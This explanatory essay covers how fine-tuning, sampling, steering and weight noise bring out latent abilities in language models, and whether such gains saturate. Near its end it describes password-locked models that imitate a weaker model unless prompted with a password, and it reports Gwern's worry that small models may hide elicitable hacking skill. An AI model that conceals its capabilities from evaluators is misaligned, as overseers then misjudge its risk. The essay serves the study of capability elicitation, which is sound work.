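# Unlocking Dormant Abilities in Language Models by Bootstrapping and Fine-Tuning, and Whether the Gains Saturate

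## The 2022 argument and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further on far less material to make it useful. The model can produce some of this later material itself. It generates many answers, a person or a program picks the good ones, and training on those makes similar answers more common. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and it often raises scores a great deal. The model may have learned a new skill, or the training may only have brought out an ability that it already had but did not show in ordinary use.

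If a model writes a thousand stories, an editor keeps the best fifty, the model trains on those fifty, and the cycle repeats, does the writing get better without limit? In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) put roughly this question to the readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk, and guessed that it does not. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, replied in the comments that harsimony had looked for the limit in the wrong place. The reply also had the awkward implication that a model may be more capable than it looks.

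### How a model produces an answer

Pretraining, the first stage, trains the network to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives typical figures of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and 1 to 20 trillion tokens of training text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the training text. The resulting network is called the base model.

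A language model generates text by sampling. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with that token added. One prompt therefore has many possible answers, each with its own probability, and the user sees only one of them.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for token i, then at temperature T the token's probability is

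pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4% at temperature 1, their probabilities are about 80%, 20% and 0.3% at temperature 0.5, and about 51%, 36% and 13% at temperature 2. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the convention that temperature 0 always selects the top-scoring token. A continuation that almost never appears at a low temperature can therefore appear regularly at a high one, with no change to the network.

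The wording of the prompt also matters, especially with a base model, which continues any text it is given, whether or not that text is a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, an unfinished sentence asking who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then drifted into executive orders, gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Both models gave the right name, but only Tülu's response would pass a test that required a usable answer. Users can narrow this gap without any training by putting a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or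 by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step", which tends to produce written reasoning before the answer.

### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. According to Lambert, the first stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe for instruction-following models, used about 10,000 examples, and the corresponding stage of Tülu 3 used about a million. Many experiments begin with a model that has already been fine-tuned this way. "Starting model" is the accurate term for such a model, because "base model" would suggest that it had only been pretrained.

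Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and adds a small correction, so that the model computes with

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant and only the thin matrices B and A change during training. The rank is the number of columns in B. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, *LoRA* (2021) reported a 10,000-fold cut in the number of trained parameters compared with full fine-tuning.

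The correction can be far smaller than that. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built an adapter that can only recombine the dominant directions already present in the weight matrices, using a handful of trained numbers shared across the layers. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached only 83%. Part of the gain from 76% may come from how the test was posed, because the paper lists the same starting model at 88.2% on GSM8K in a second set of runs, with a baseline from earlier work. But the second set also covers harder mathematics, and there the average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6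 billion were trained.

The experiment used what is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on how the Tülu 3 models were trained, introduced the name for a method that replaces a learned model of human preferences with a function that verifies answers. A checker is anything outside the model that marks an answer right or wrong. Lambert gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts a final answer in a box, and a program compares that answer with the correct sum, 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In the second, the model is asked to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and unit tests run the code on inputs whose correct outputs the developer knows.

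Training then repeats a cycle in which the model attempts each problem several times, the checker scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the update is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. The model sees no correct solutions except those it produces itself. If all attempts at a problem fail or all succeed, the scores don't favor any attempt over another. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

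The checker also provides very little information, at one bit per attempt. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, a run with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems yields about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model used, Llama 3.1 8B, has about three million parameters, and the company found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

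### Counting attempts with pass@k

If answers are random draws, a single attempt is a poor measure of what a model can do. The usual remedy is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. For one problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. Its pass@1 on that problem is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, so its pass@256 is about 92%. A user who asks once will almost certainly conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, even though someone who sampled 256 answers and could check them would very likely find a correct one. If the model's success rate is exactly zero, more attempts do not help.

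Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the measure standard. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. They drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed an unbiased estimate, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain at least one correct answer, and they averaged it over the problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The value of p can vary widely within one test. On three problems printed in the paper, the 12-billion-parameter Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. For the hardest of the three, a p of 0.005 gives a pass@100 of about 39%.

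When a model gets more attempts, it also helps to vary them more by raising the sampling temperature. For a smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

A high pass@k means that a model's k attempts usually include a correct one, but the correct one still has to be found. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems at the first attempt. When Chen and colleagues used the unit tests to select the best of a hundred attempts, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the attempt with the highest average log-probability under the model, it solved 44.5%, so most of the improvement depended on the unit tests.

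### The exchange between harsimony and Gwern

harsimony's post of 27 May 2022, which its writer marked as tentative, describes a loop of four steps. The model writes prompts for short stories and then writes the stories; the stories, or only the good ones, become training data; and the loop repeats. Without any selection harsimony expected little from this. The new stories are at best about as good as those in the original training text, so training on them mainly tilts the model towards writing stories, with some benefit to neighbouring tasks, such as longer stories, and some damage to unrelated ones, perhaps making lists.

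The forecast was more hopeful with selection. Progress then depends on how often the model writes a good story and how well the filter, whoever or whatever chooses the stories, recognises one. As the model improves, the filter has more good stories to choose from, so harsimony expected the gains to speed up at first. They end when all of the model's stories look equally good to the filter. If people do the choosing, the gains are limited by how well they can tell a very good story from a slightly better one. Bootstrapping therefore seemed less likely to produce a dangerous increase in capability than scaling, which means training larger models on more data.

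Gwern agreed that the quality of the filter matters but thought this was a narrow view of the problem. Some of these methods have no filter; for example, a model can train on the average of all its own predictions. The question to ask of any such method is "where is new information coming from?" In some tasks computation can supply it, as when a program learns Go by playing against itself. In others it can't, yet performance still improves, as when a small GPT-3 became much better at translating French after training on a larger GPT-3's translations.

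Gwern proposed an explanation for that second sort of gain. A pretrained network acts like an ensemble, a weighted blend of many sub-models, each corresponding to a different guess about what task the text belongs to. The right sub-model ranks near the top but not first, and a small amount of well-aimed training is enough to move it into first place.

Majority voting is the simplest example of the mechanism. The model answers each question 20 times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and teaches the model to give it every time. Nothing outside the model confirms that this answer is right. But if right answers tend to agree while errors scatter, the training penalises the sub-models behind the errors, and the model learns to produce in one attempt the answer that previously took a vote to find. Little improvement is left after that. Gwern called this "a trick that only works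 once", while allowing that a few more rounds might refine the result. Repeating the loop cannot teach the model a fact for which pretraining provided no evidence, such as the gender of some French noun.

The two drew different lessons about safety. Gwern's example was a code model such as Codex. Its training text contains security patches, hacking tools and discussions of both, so it will have learned something about breaking into software, although nobody trained it to do this. A request for an attack will sometimes succeed but more often fail. A model 10 or 100 times larger would do better, but perhaps only because it is better at working out what an odd prompt means. In that case, some self-training might get the same performance from the small model. Alternatively, the small model may never have learned the skill well enough for any method to bring it out. Gwern could not tell which,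 and called it a purely empirical question. Gwern worried that a model a hundred times smaller, which everyone assumes is harmless, could beat the large one when prompted in just the right way.

harsimony accepted most of this while defending the filter, on the grounds that in self-play the opponent does the filter's job. The performance of a sub-model, harsimony added, should be limited by the relevant data in its earlier training, with "relevant" taken broadly, since English grammar can help with French. A practical suggestion followed: fine-tune a model until it has more or less converged before deploying it, so that its performance is less likely to change suddenly afterwards. On self-play they ended up fairly close, with Gwern agreeing that a model of fixed size must level off unless it is big enough to solve the game outright.

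Lambert's later textbook describes a related "elicitation" theory of post-training (all training after pretraining), in which developers amplify valuable behaviours that the base model already has. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular tests rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and kept most of the pretraining unchanged. He now expects the theory to hold only for lighter training, because the leading developers use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

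### The argument in six premises

Gwern wrote a forum comment and did not set out a proof, but the reasoning comes apart into six claims.

1. A network holds many sub-models. A sub-model is a way of behaving, suited to one task, that the network can already produce but does not produce by default.

2. Ordinary prompting often fails to select the best of them. The prompt leaves the task uncertain, and the output mixes good sub-models with poor ones. Gwern took the large effects of small changes in wording as a sign of this.

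3. Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning raise the weight of the best sub-model. Sampling and filtering do so from outside, by picking its answers out of the pile. Fine-tuning changes the network so that those answers come first.

4. These methods add no information about the task. Gwern asserted this for cases like the majority vote, which is a closed loop: every signal, including the selection, comes from the model itself. Go was an explicit exception, because there the rules of the game let computation generate more information.

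5. So the gains stop once the best sub-model has the lead. If its best is not good enough, further rounds will not make it so.

6. So a weak showing does not prove a weak ability. In Gwern's words, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." This conclusion needs only the existence of sub-models that ordinary prompts miss and other methods can reach. It would stand even if bootstrapping did add information and the gains never stopped.

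## What a dormant sub-model could be inside a network

The premise that a network holds many sub-models is a claim about mechanism only if a sub-model carries over between questions. Whatever brings it out on some questions should also bring it out on others that weren't used to find it. Without this requirement, no result could count against the premise. For example, if a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, we can always describe its output as a mixture of a sub-model that is always right, with weight 1%, and one that is always wrong, with weight 99%, but this only restates the success rate.

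Researchers have defined a dormant sub-model in three ways that are precise enough to test. It could be a term in a probability mixture, a setting of the weights close to the trained one, or a direction in the network's internal activity. A network can have an ability under one definition but not another.

### A weighted mixture of task models

The mixture is the closest to what Gwern described. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be complete ways of answering, such as translating into French or continuing a forum post, and let wᵢ be the weight of each. For a prompt x and an answer y,

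p(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y|x),

where the weights add up to 1. Drawing an answer from this formula amounts to picking a task model at random, according to the weights, and letting it write. If the right one has a weight of 0.001, it supplies about one answer in a thousand.

Examples in the prompt change the weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its task model gives to the examples, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the odds in favour of the right task model start at 1 to 999, and every example is four times as likely under that model as under the rest. Each example then multiplies the odds by four, so after five examples they are 1,024 to 999, which is a weight of 51%. Most of the change happens between the third example and the sixth, as the weight rises from 6% to 20%, 51% and then 80%. It reaches 99.9% after ten. The weight is still so low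 after three examples that a user who gave up then would conclude that examples do not help.

If a task model's weight starts at zero, no number of examples will raise it, because the rule updates weights by multiplication. The formula also separates elicitation from teaching. Elicitation raises a weight wᵢ, either for one conversation through a prompt or permanently through fine-tuning, while teaching changes one of the pᵢ or adds a new one.

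In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation for few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them as the first to interpret it as Bayesian inference. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, after reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from examples. They proposed that every document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of name, nationality and occupation in a short biography. To predict the next word well, a network has to infer the concept from the text so far, and a list of examples triggers the same inference.

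They proved that in an idealised version of this setting, the weight of every wrong concept approaches zero as the examples accumulate. This holds if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure ("German" is an odd word to find just before "Mahatma Gandhi"). The proof also assumes that the right concept is among those behind the pretraining text and starts with some weight.

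To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts, each a random process with its own rules for which token follows which. Networks trained on these documents learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. When the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed on prompts built from five concepts that were absent from pretraining, as the formula predicts for concepts with zero weight.

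One of their results concerns how well a network uses the concepts it has. A 12-layer and a 16-layer network predicted the pretraining language equally well, but the 16-layer network scored 85% on the prompts and the 12-layer network scored 81%. This fits Gwern's suspicion that large models do better partly because they are better at working out the task from the prompt.

Real networks follow Bayes' rule only roughly. In the worked example, the order of the examples cannot matter because the product is the same in any order. In the artificial language, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a more general objection, that language models violate the martingale property. If the order of the data carries no information, and a Bayesian keeps drawing new examples from their own predictions and learning from them, their predictions should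 not drift in any predictable direction. There is evidence that language models do drift, and some researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian at all. The mixture formula seems safest as a guide to which direction examples push a model and how suddenly the model changes, but it is a poor guide to exactly how many examples are needed.

### Nearby weights

A mixture describes a network's outputs but doesn't specify where the task models are. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for them in the weights by adding random noise to every weight of a trained network and testing whether the result was better at some task. This very crude search works surprisingly often on a large pretrained network, but it is hopeless on an untrained one.

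Their measure is the solution density. If s(θ) is the score of a network with weights θ, and ε is random Gaussian noise of size σ, then

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

It is the chance that a randomly chosen set of weights near the trained ones beats them by at least m. Gan and Isola measured it with σ = 0.001 on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it rose with model size at every margin they report. On the GSM8K word problems, the share of the 500 noisy copies that matched the original rose from essentially zero for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

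Those last figures are less striking than they look because they include copies that merely match the original, which a copy hardly changed by the noise will do about half the time. Some of the rise may occur only because bigger networks tolerate noise better. The rise in copies that gain five percentage points or more is harder to explain this way.

Gan and Isola then asked whether the good copies were better at every task or were specialists, which would make the pretrained weights a compromise among nearby specialists. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks covering mathematics, code, story writing and chemistry. The rankings agreed less as the models grew, and some copies that did well at mathematics did badly at chemistry. This suggests that the copies were specialists, although random error in the scores would also make the rankings differ.

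An experiment on a much smaller network hints at where the specialists come from. Gan and Isola trained the network to continue simple curves, then tested it on a straight line. When pretraining covered many kinds of curve, including waves, steps and lines, random changes to the weights produced many different continuations, some of them close to the line. When pretraining covered only lines, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes did not improve it. Without pretraining, random changes had almost no effect. So the variety near the trained weights seems to reflect the variety of the training data, as one would expect from a mixture.

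They turned the observation into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make N copies of the starting model, typically 5,000, and add different random noise to each.
2. Run every copy on the same 200 training problems and score its answers.
3. Keep the K best copies, usually 50, and discard the rest.
4. Give each new problem to all K copies and return their most common answer.

RandOpt doesn't train any copy on its mistakes, and it runs its steps only once. All its information about the task comes from the scores, and picking one copy out of 5,000 takes only about 12 bits. Yet RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters with the same training compute.

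The vote accounts for a good part of that. RandOpt does much worse with a single copy than with 50, and the main comparison allowed the models trained with PPO and GRPO only one answer per problem. When Gan and Isola applied voting to those models too, the versions based on OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt with 2,000 copies of the same model reached 70%, in 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors. Voting is also not essential when the model is used. Fine-tuning a single Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the answers of the 50 best copies raised its GSM8K score from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the full ensemble.

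Some of what the noise unlocks is trivial. For the same 3-billion-parameter model, Gan and Isola sorted the GSM8K test problems by what had changed. RandOpt scored 86.7% overall. In 19.0% of the problems, the starting model already had the right number but in a format that the strict marking rejected, and RandOpt fixed the format. In another 12.3%, the starting model's answer was wrong and RandOpt's was right. Only 0.7% went from right to wrong. By this count, about three-fifths of the improvement came from formatting. Better reasoning in any single copy contributed at most the remaining 12.3%, since voting corrects some errors by itself.

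These numbers support the milder version of Gwern's claim. Some weights close to the trained ones give better answers, and very little selection is enough to find them. But putting the answer in the right place is very different from having a hidden talent for mathematics.

Adding more copies helps at first, but the gains then flatten, as Gwern's argument predicts, even when the number of copies grows by constant multiples. Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require searching outside the neighbourhood of the trained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing. The benefit also depended on model size. RandOpt did nothing for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 0.1 billion parameters, and little for a model with 0.5 billion. The benefit jumped at around 1.5 billion and then shrank as the starting models improved. Where most random changes help, even a badly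 aimed training signal might help too. Gan and Isola offer this as a partial explanation for reports that training on random rewards sometimes works.

An independent test found the effect in some models but not in others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, drew 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models at each of several noise sizes, kept the 20 that did best on one set of problems, and tested those 20 on different problems. A copy passed if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least ten percentage points. On GSM8K, 87% of the selected copies of Qwen2.5-3B passed, so the improvement there is clearly not an accident of scoring. For ten of the 18 models, at most 3% passed. Specialists near the trained weights are therefore common in some networks, but 300 guesses are often too few to find a strong one.

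### A direction in the activations

As a network reads a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the hidden state while the model runs, without changing its weights. If adding one vector is enough to produce a behaviour, the network already had the machinery for that behaviour, and the vector only activated it. This is the most literal sense in which a network could contain a dormant sub-model.

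Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tied steering to the mixture. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum:

log (odds after the examples) = log (prior odds) + log (likelihood ratio of the examples).

They propose that steering moves the first term and examples move the second, so their effects should add. In the worked example above, a vector that raised the prior odds sixteenfold would reduce the number of examples needed by two.

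They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was something the model would say. The target was an attitude the model normally gives a low probability, such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. With up to 128 examples in the prompt, agreement with the target attitude followed an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the curve sideways. A formula fitted to some steering strengths predicted the model's behaviour at others with a correlation of 0.98. Later examples counted for less than earlier ones, which simple Bayesian updating does not allow for. Saying yes or no to an attitude takes no skill, so the experiment shows that the accounting works for dispositions but not that it works for abilities.

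Gröger and colleagues studied abilities by measuring how a LoRA changes the hidden state. For each input, they subtracted the starting model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. They split the difference into its average over all inputs, which is one constant vector per layer, and a remainder that varies from input to input. When they replaced what the LoRA adds with the constant part alone, the models kept 85% of the gain in accuracy across 17 tasks and 18 models.

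When they instead removed the constant part and kept the remainder, 61% of the gain survived, and two other ways of removing the constant left 75% and 84%. On these tasks, a LoRA seems to store much of its benefit twice, once in each part. The experiment shows that a constant is nearly sufficient, but not that the LoRA mainly works through it.

The shift adapter of Gröger and colleagues tests the sufficiency claim directly. It adds one trained vector per layer to the hidden state at every position, and the vector is the same for every input. Over the 17 tasks and 18 models, it averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the starting models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it had about 43,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the LoRA. (The 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues is far smaller, but it alters weight matrices, so it can treat different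 inputs differently.) The shift adapter and the LoRA also corrected largely the same answers. Of the questions that one newly answered correctly, the other also newly answered 82% correctly, compared with 51% expected by chance.

A constant vector can have this effect because the layers above it are nonlinear. They combine the same vector with a different hidden state for each question, which produces different results. The differences between answers therefore all come from computation in the frozen network. The vector also does not improve the model in general. A shift adapter trained on one task raised accuracy on that task by 12.4 points and changed average accuracy on the other 16 tasks by less than half a point.

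How impressive the gains are depends on the tasks. All 17 have a short list of possible answers, and about a third of the total gain comes from two tests in which the model sorts articles by topic. On one, DBpedia, accuracy rose from 51% to 98.5%. A model that can already tell a company from a village may only need to learn which labels the test uses. Accuracy rose less on harder material, from 29.7% to 39.2% on algebra word problems and from 20.5% to 27.7% on graduate-level questions.

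The evidence for long written reasoning comes from a 2025 study by Sinii and colleagues, as summarised by Gröger and colleagues. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and matched fully trained reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks. Each vector is the same for every input, which they saw as a limitation that might cap performance. Gröger and colleagues think this sameness explains the result. In their view, the network could already reason in this way, and the vector put it in the right state.

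Finding the right vector is a separate problem. The usual method is to take the difference between a model's hidden states with and without some behaviour. Gröger and colleagues tested such methods on nine behaviours, and the best extracted vectors scored 0.17 on average, while trained shift adapters scored 0.68. The extracted vectors almost never got the models to answer in French, although the models could do so when instructed to in a system prompt. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

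#### Lookup tables as the hard case

A constant vector can also carry new content, so producing an ability by adding one does not by itself show that the model already had that ability. Gröger and colleagues made up lookup tables that assign each letter of the alphabet an unrelated word. A shift adapter learned these tables, which the model cannot have learned in pretraining. In larger tests, the adapter held about 200 entries before it began to lose them.

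Such cases can be recognised by their failure on new inputs. After training on eight letters, a shift adapter answered 28% of held-out prompts that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with any other. For behaviours such as answering in French or as a pirate, training on eight examples produced 59% of the gain from 80 examples, measured on unseen questions. Training carried over to new inputs for the behaviours but hardly at all for the letters, and this separates a real sub-model from a relabelled success rate. Carry-over is better evidence than the adapter's size, because the same small vector can produce either result.

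A constant push depends on what the network already represents, so the starting model can be used to predict whether the push will work. Gröger and colleagues gave four models lists of made-up words with rules for labelling them, such as the number of words or vowels modulo 3. Before any training, they checked whether a simple linear formula could predict the correct label from the hidden states. The formula worked for rules based on the first letter and the number of words, and shift adapters learned those rules. It was close to chance for the vowel count, and so were the shift adapters, at 36% to 40% where guessing gives 33%. A LoRA of rank 64, which can begin to build what the network lacks, did somewhat better on two of the models, at 52% and 55%.

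### Where the three pictures come apart

The disagreement is clearest in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which were saved at intervals during pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tried to make the model answer in 42 languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. The table shows how many of these languages worked, as a range over three runs.

| Method | After 9 billion tokens of pretraining | After 105 billion tokens |
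|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 6–13 | 17–21 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |
| Full LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Constant part of the LoRA alone | 0 | 37–40 |

After 105 billion tokens, prompting shows only half of what the model can do, and a constant push along a single direction recovers nearly all the rest. This is a dormant ability in Gwern's sense. The earlier checkpoint is harder to classify. A LoRA trained on 160 questions per language finds a nearby setting of the weights that has the ability for nearly every language, but almost no language has a single direction that recovers it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the ability had not yet formed. One could equally say that it had formed but that no single direction controlled it yet. The premise that "the network holds many sub-models" does not settle which description is right.

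Methods that produce the same behaviour can also work differently inside the network. In both instruction-tuned and base models, examples in the prompt pushed, on average, in a direction almost at right angles to that of a trained shift adapter, though the resulting changes in the hidden state partly converged in the later layers. In the mixture formula, a prompt and a fine-tuning run both raise the same wᵢ. That can be an accurate description of the output even if the two don't act on the same mechanism in the network.

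The word "sub-model" also suggests a separate part for each task, and some evidence suggests that the changes made by fine-tuning are separated this way. By Gröger and colleagues' account, Panigrahi and colleagues found in 2023 that copying 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into the base model preserved over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. In a model fine-tuned on several tasks at once, the tasks used nearly separate sets of weights. But these results show where the changes are, not where the ability is, because the other 99.99% of the network still does the computing for every task.

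The lookup tables show such sharing directly. Gröger and colleagues averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to isolate what they had in common, and then trained a second vector to hold the entries of a new table. With only the common part, the model behaved as if it were consulting a table and invented an entry 98% of the time. It wrote ordinary text when given only the entries, and returned the correct table's entries when the common part was combined with the entries of any one table. Because one operation served every table, counting one sub-model per table would badly misdescribe the network.

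A network can combine shared parts in ways that its training data never did. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. A model that only mixed the three kinds of picture in the data would give small blue circles no weight, and more evidence could not raise it. The networks learned to draw them anyway, because they came to handle colour and size separately. They could do this before prompting revealed it, since for part of training, changing a network's internal activity produced the right picture while the ordinary prompt still failed.

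Xie and colleagues, whose networks had failed on unfamiliar concepts, also suggested that a model might handle some new concepts if it learned general operations, such as copying and reordering, that it could apply to new material. If so, the list of sub-models is not complete when pretraining ends, and the best of them is not a fixed limit on what the model can do. A new combination of their parts may give an answer that no existing sub-model would. The mixture formula gives no way to tell whether training that finds such a combination has elicited an ability or taught one.

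## How to tell eliciting an ability from teaching one

In the mixture formula, elicitation raises the weight of an existing sub-model, while teaching changes a sub-model or adds one. Nobody can measure those weights in a real network, and an experimenter usually has only the scores before and after fine-tuning. Either process can produce the same scores. Suppose fine-tuning raises two models' scores on a set of chemistry questions from 0% to 80%. One model may already have had the chemistry knowledge but misinterpreted the task, while the other may have learned the chemistry from the training examples.

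Developers can deliberately build a model that has an ability but doesn't normally show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password. Scores from before and after fine-tuning don't show how much training the change took, which is what most attempts to separate elicitation from teaching try to measure.

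### Counting the bits a model absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal, which scores predictions in bits. If a model gives the correct label probability p, its loss on that label is −log₂ p, which is 2 bits at 25%, 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%.

The loss on a label is also the length of the message needed to send that label to someone who has the same model. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their labels, Bob has only the questions, and both start with identical copies of the model. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's prediction. Both train their copies on it in the same way, and Alice moves on to the second label. When she finishes, they have the same trained model, and the total length of her message is the sum of the losses on the labels, each measured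 just before training on that label.

Some of that message did not improve the model, because even the trained model predicts new labels imperfectly. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what n new labels would still cost. The remainder is the excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the weights just before training on that label, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on unseen questions. EDL adds up how much the loss on each label, measured just before training on it, exceeds the finished model's average loss.

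Take two models that start by guessing on four-choice questions, at 2 bits per label. Both end up giving the right choice a probability of 90%, at 0.15 bits per label. The first model catches on after one label, giving the second a probability of 80% (0.32 bits) and all later ones 90%. After eight labels,

EDL = (2 + 0.32 + 6 × 0.15) − 8 × 0.15 ≈ 2 bits.

Further labels add nothing. The second model's loss falls in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.15 over 1,000 labels. Its average loss is about 1.075 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.075 − 0.15), or 925 bits. The two models start and end with the same accuracy, but the second absorbed over 400 times as much information.

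The mixture formula gives a reason to expect elicitation to take so few bits. A Bayesian mixture gives any sequence of labels at least wᵢ times the probability that sub-model i gives it. Alice's message is therefore at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits longer than if she had used the right sub-model from the start, however many labels she sends. If training ends with a model that predicts exactly as well as that sub-model, the expected EDL cannot exceed log₂(1/wᵢ). For a sub-model with a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits. No such limit applies if the right task model is missing from the mixture. Real fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule only loosely, so the limit indicates the rough scale but is not guaranteed to hold.

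#### Random labels, decisive examples and formats

In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy cases, coin tosses decide the labels. Each label takes 1 bit to encode when the model first sees it, and a new label still takes 1 bit after training, so the expected EDL is zero even if the model memorises every toss. They report that shuffling the labels of real tasks also brings EDL close to zero. But EDL is also near zero when training fails, or when the model showed the ability fully from the start, so a low value means little unless the model also improved.

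A single example can provide a lot of information. Suppose that eight rules are equally plausible and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. The model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so a "yes" provides 3 bits and identifies the right rule. Donoway and colleagues offer this kind of case against the belief that a binary label can provide at most one bit. That limit does hold on average. Here, "no" would be the answer seven times in eight and would rule out only one rule, so the average over both outcomes is 0.54 bits. Because of the one-bit limit, picking one sub-model out of a thousand equally likely ones takes at least ten yes-or-no labels on average, while one long written answer could be enough.

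Learning an answer's format can look like elicitation, even if the model still has to learn the subject from thousands of examples. Many tasks require the model to find an answer and also to write it in an expected form, such as "The answer is X". The model learns the form quickly, so it absorbs a lot of information from the first few examples and then much less. Gan and Isola attributed about three-fifths of one improvement to formatting. To avoid this confusion, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

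Teaching should produce a different curve. Imagine a task made up of K separate facts, each of which saves Δ bits per question once the model has met it, with training examples that draw on the facts at random. For n examples, Donoway and colleagues derive

EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

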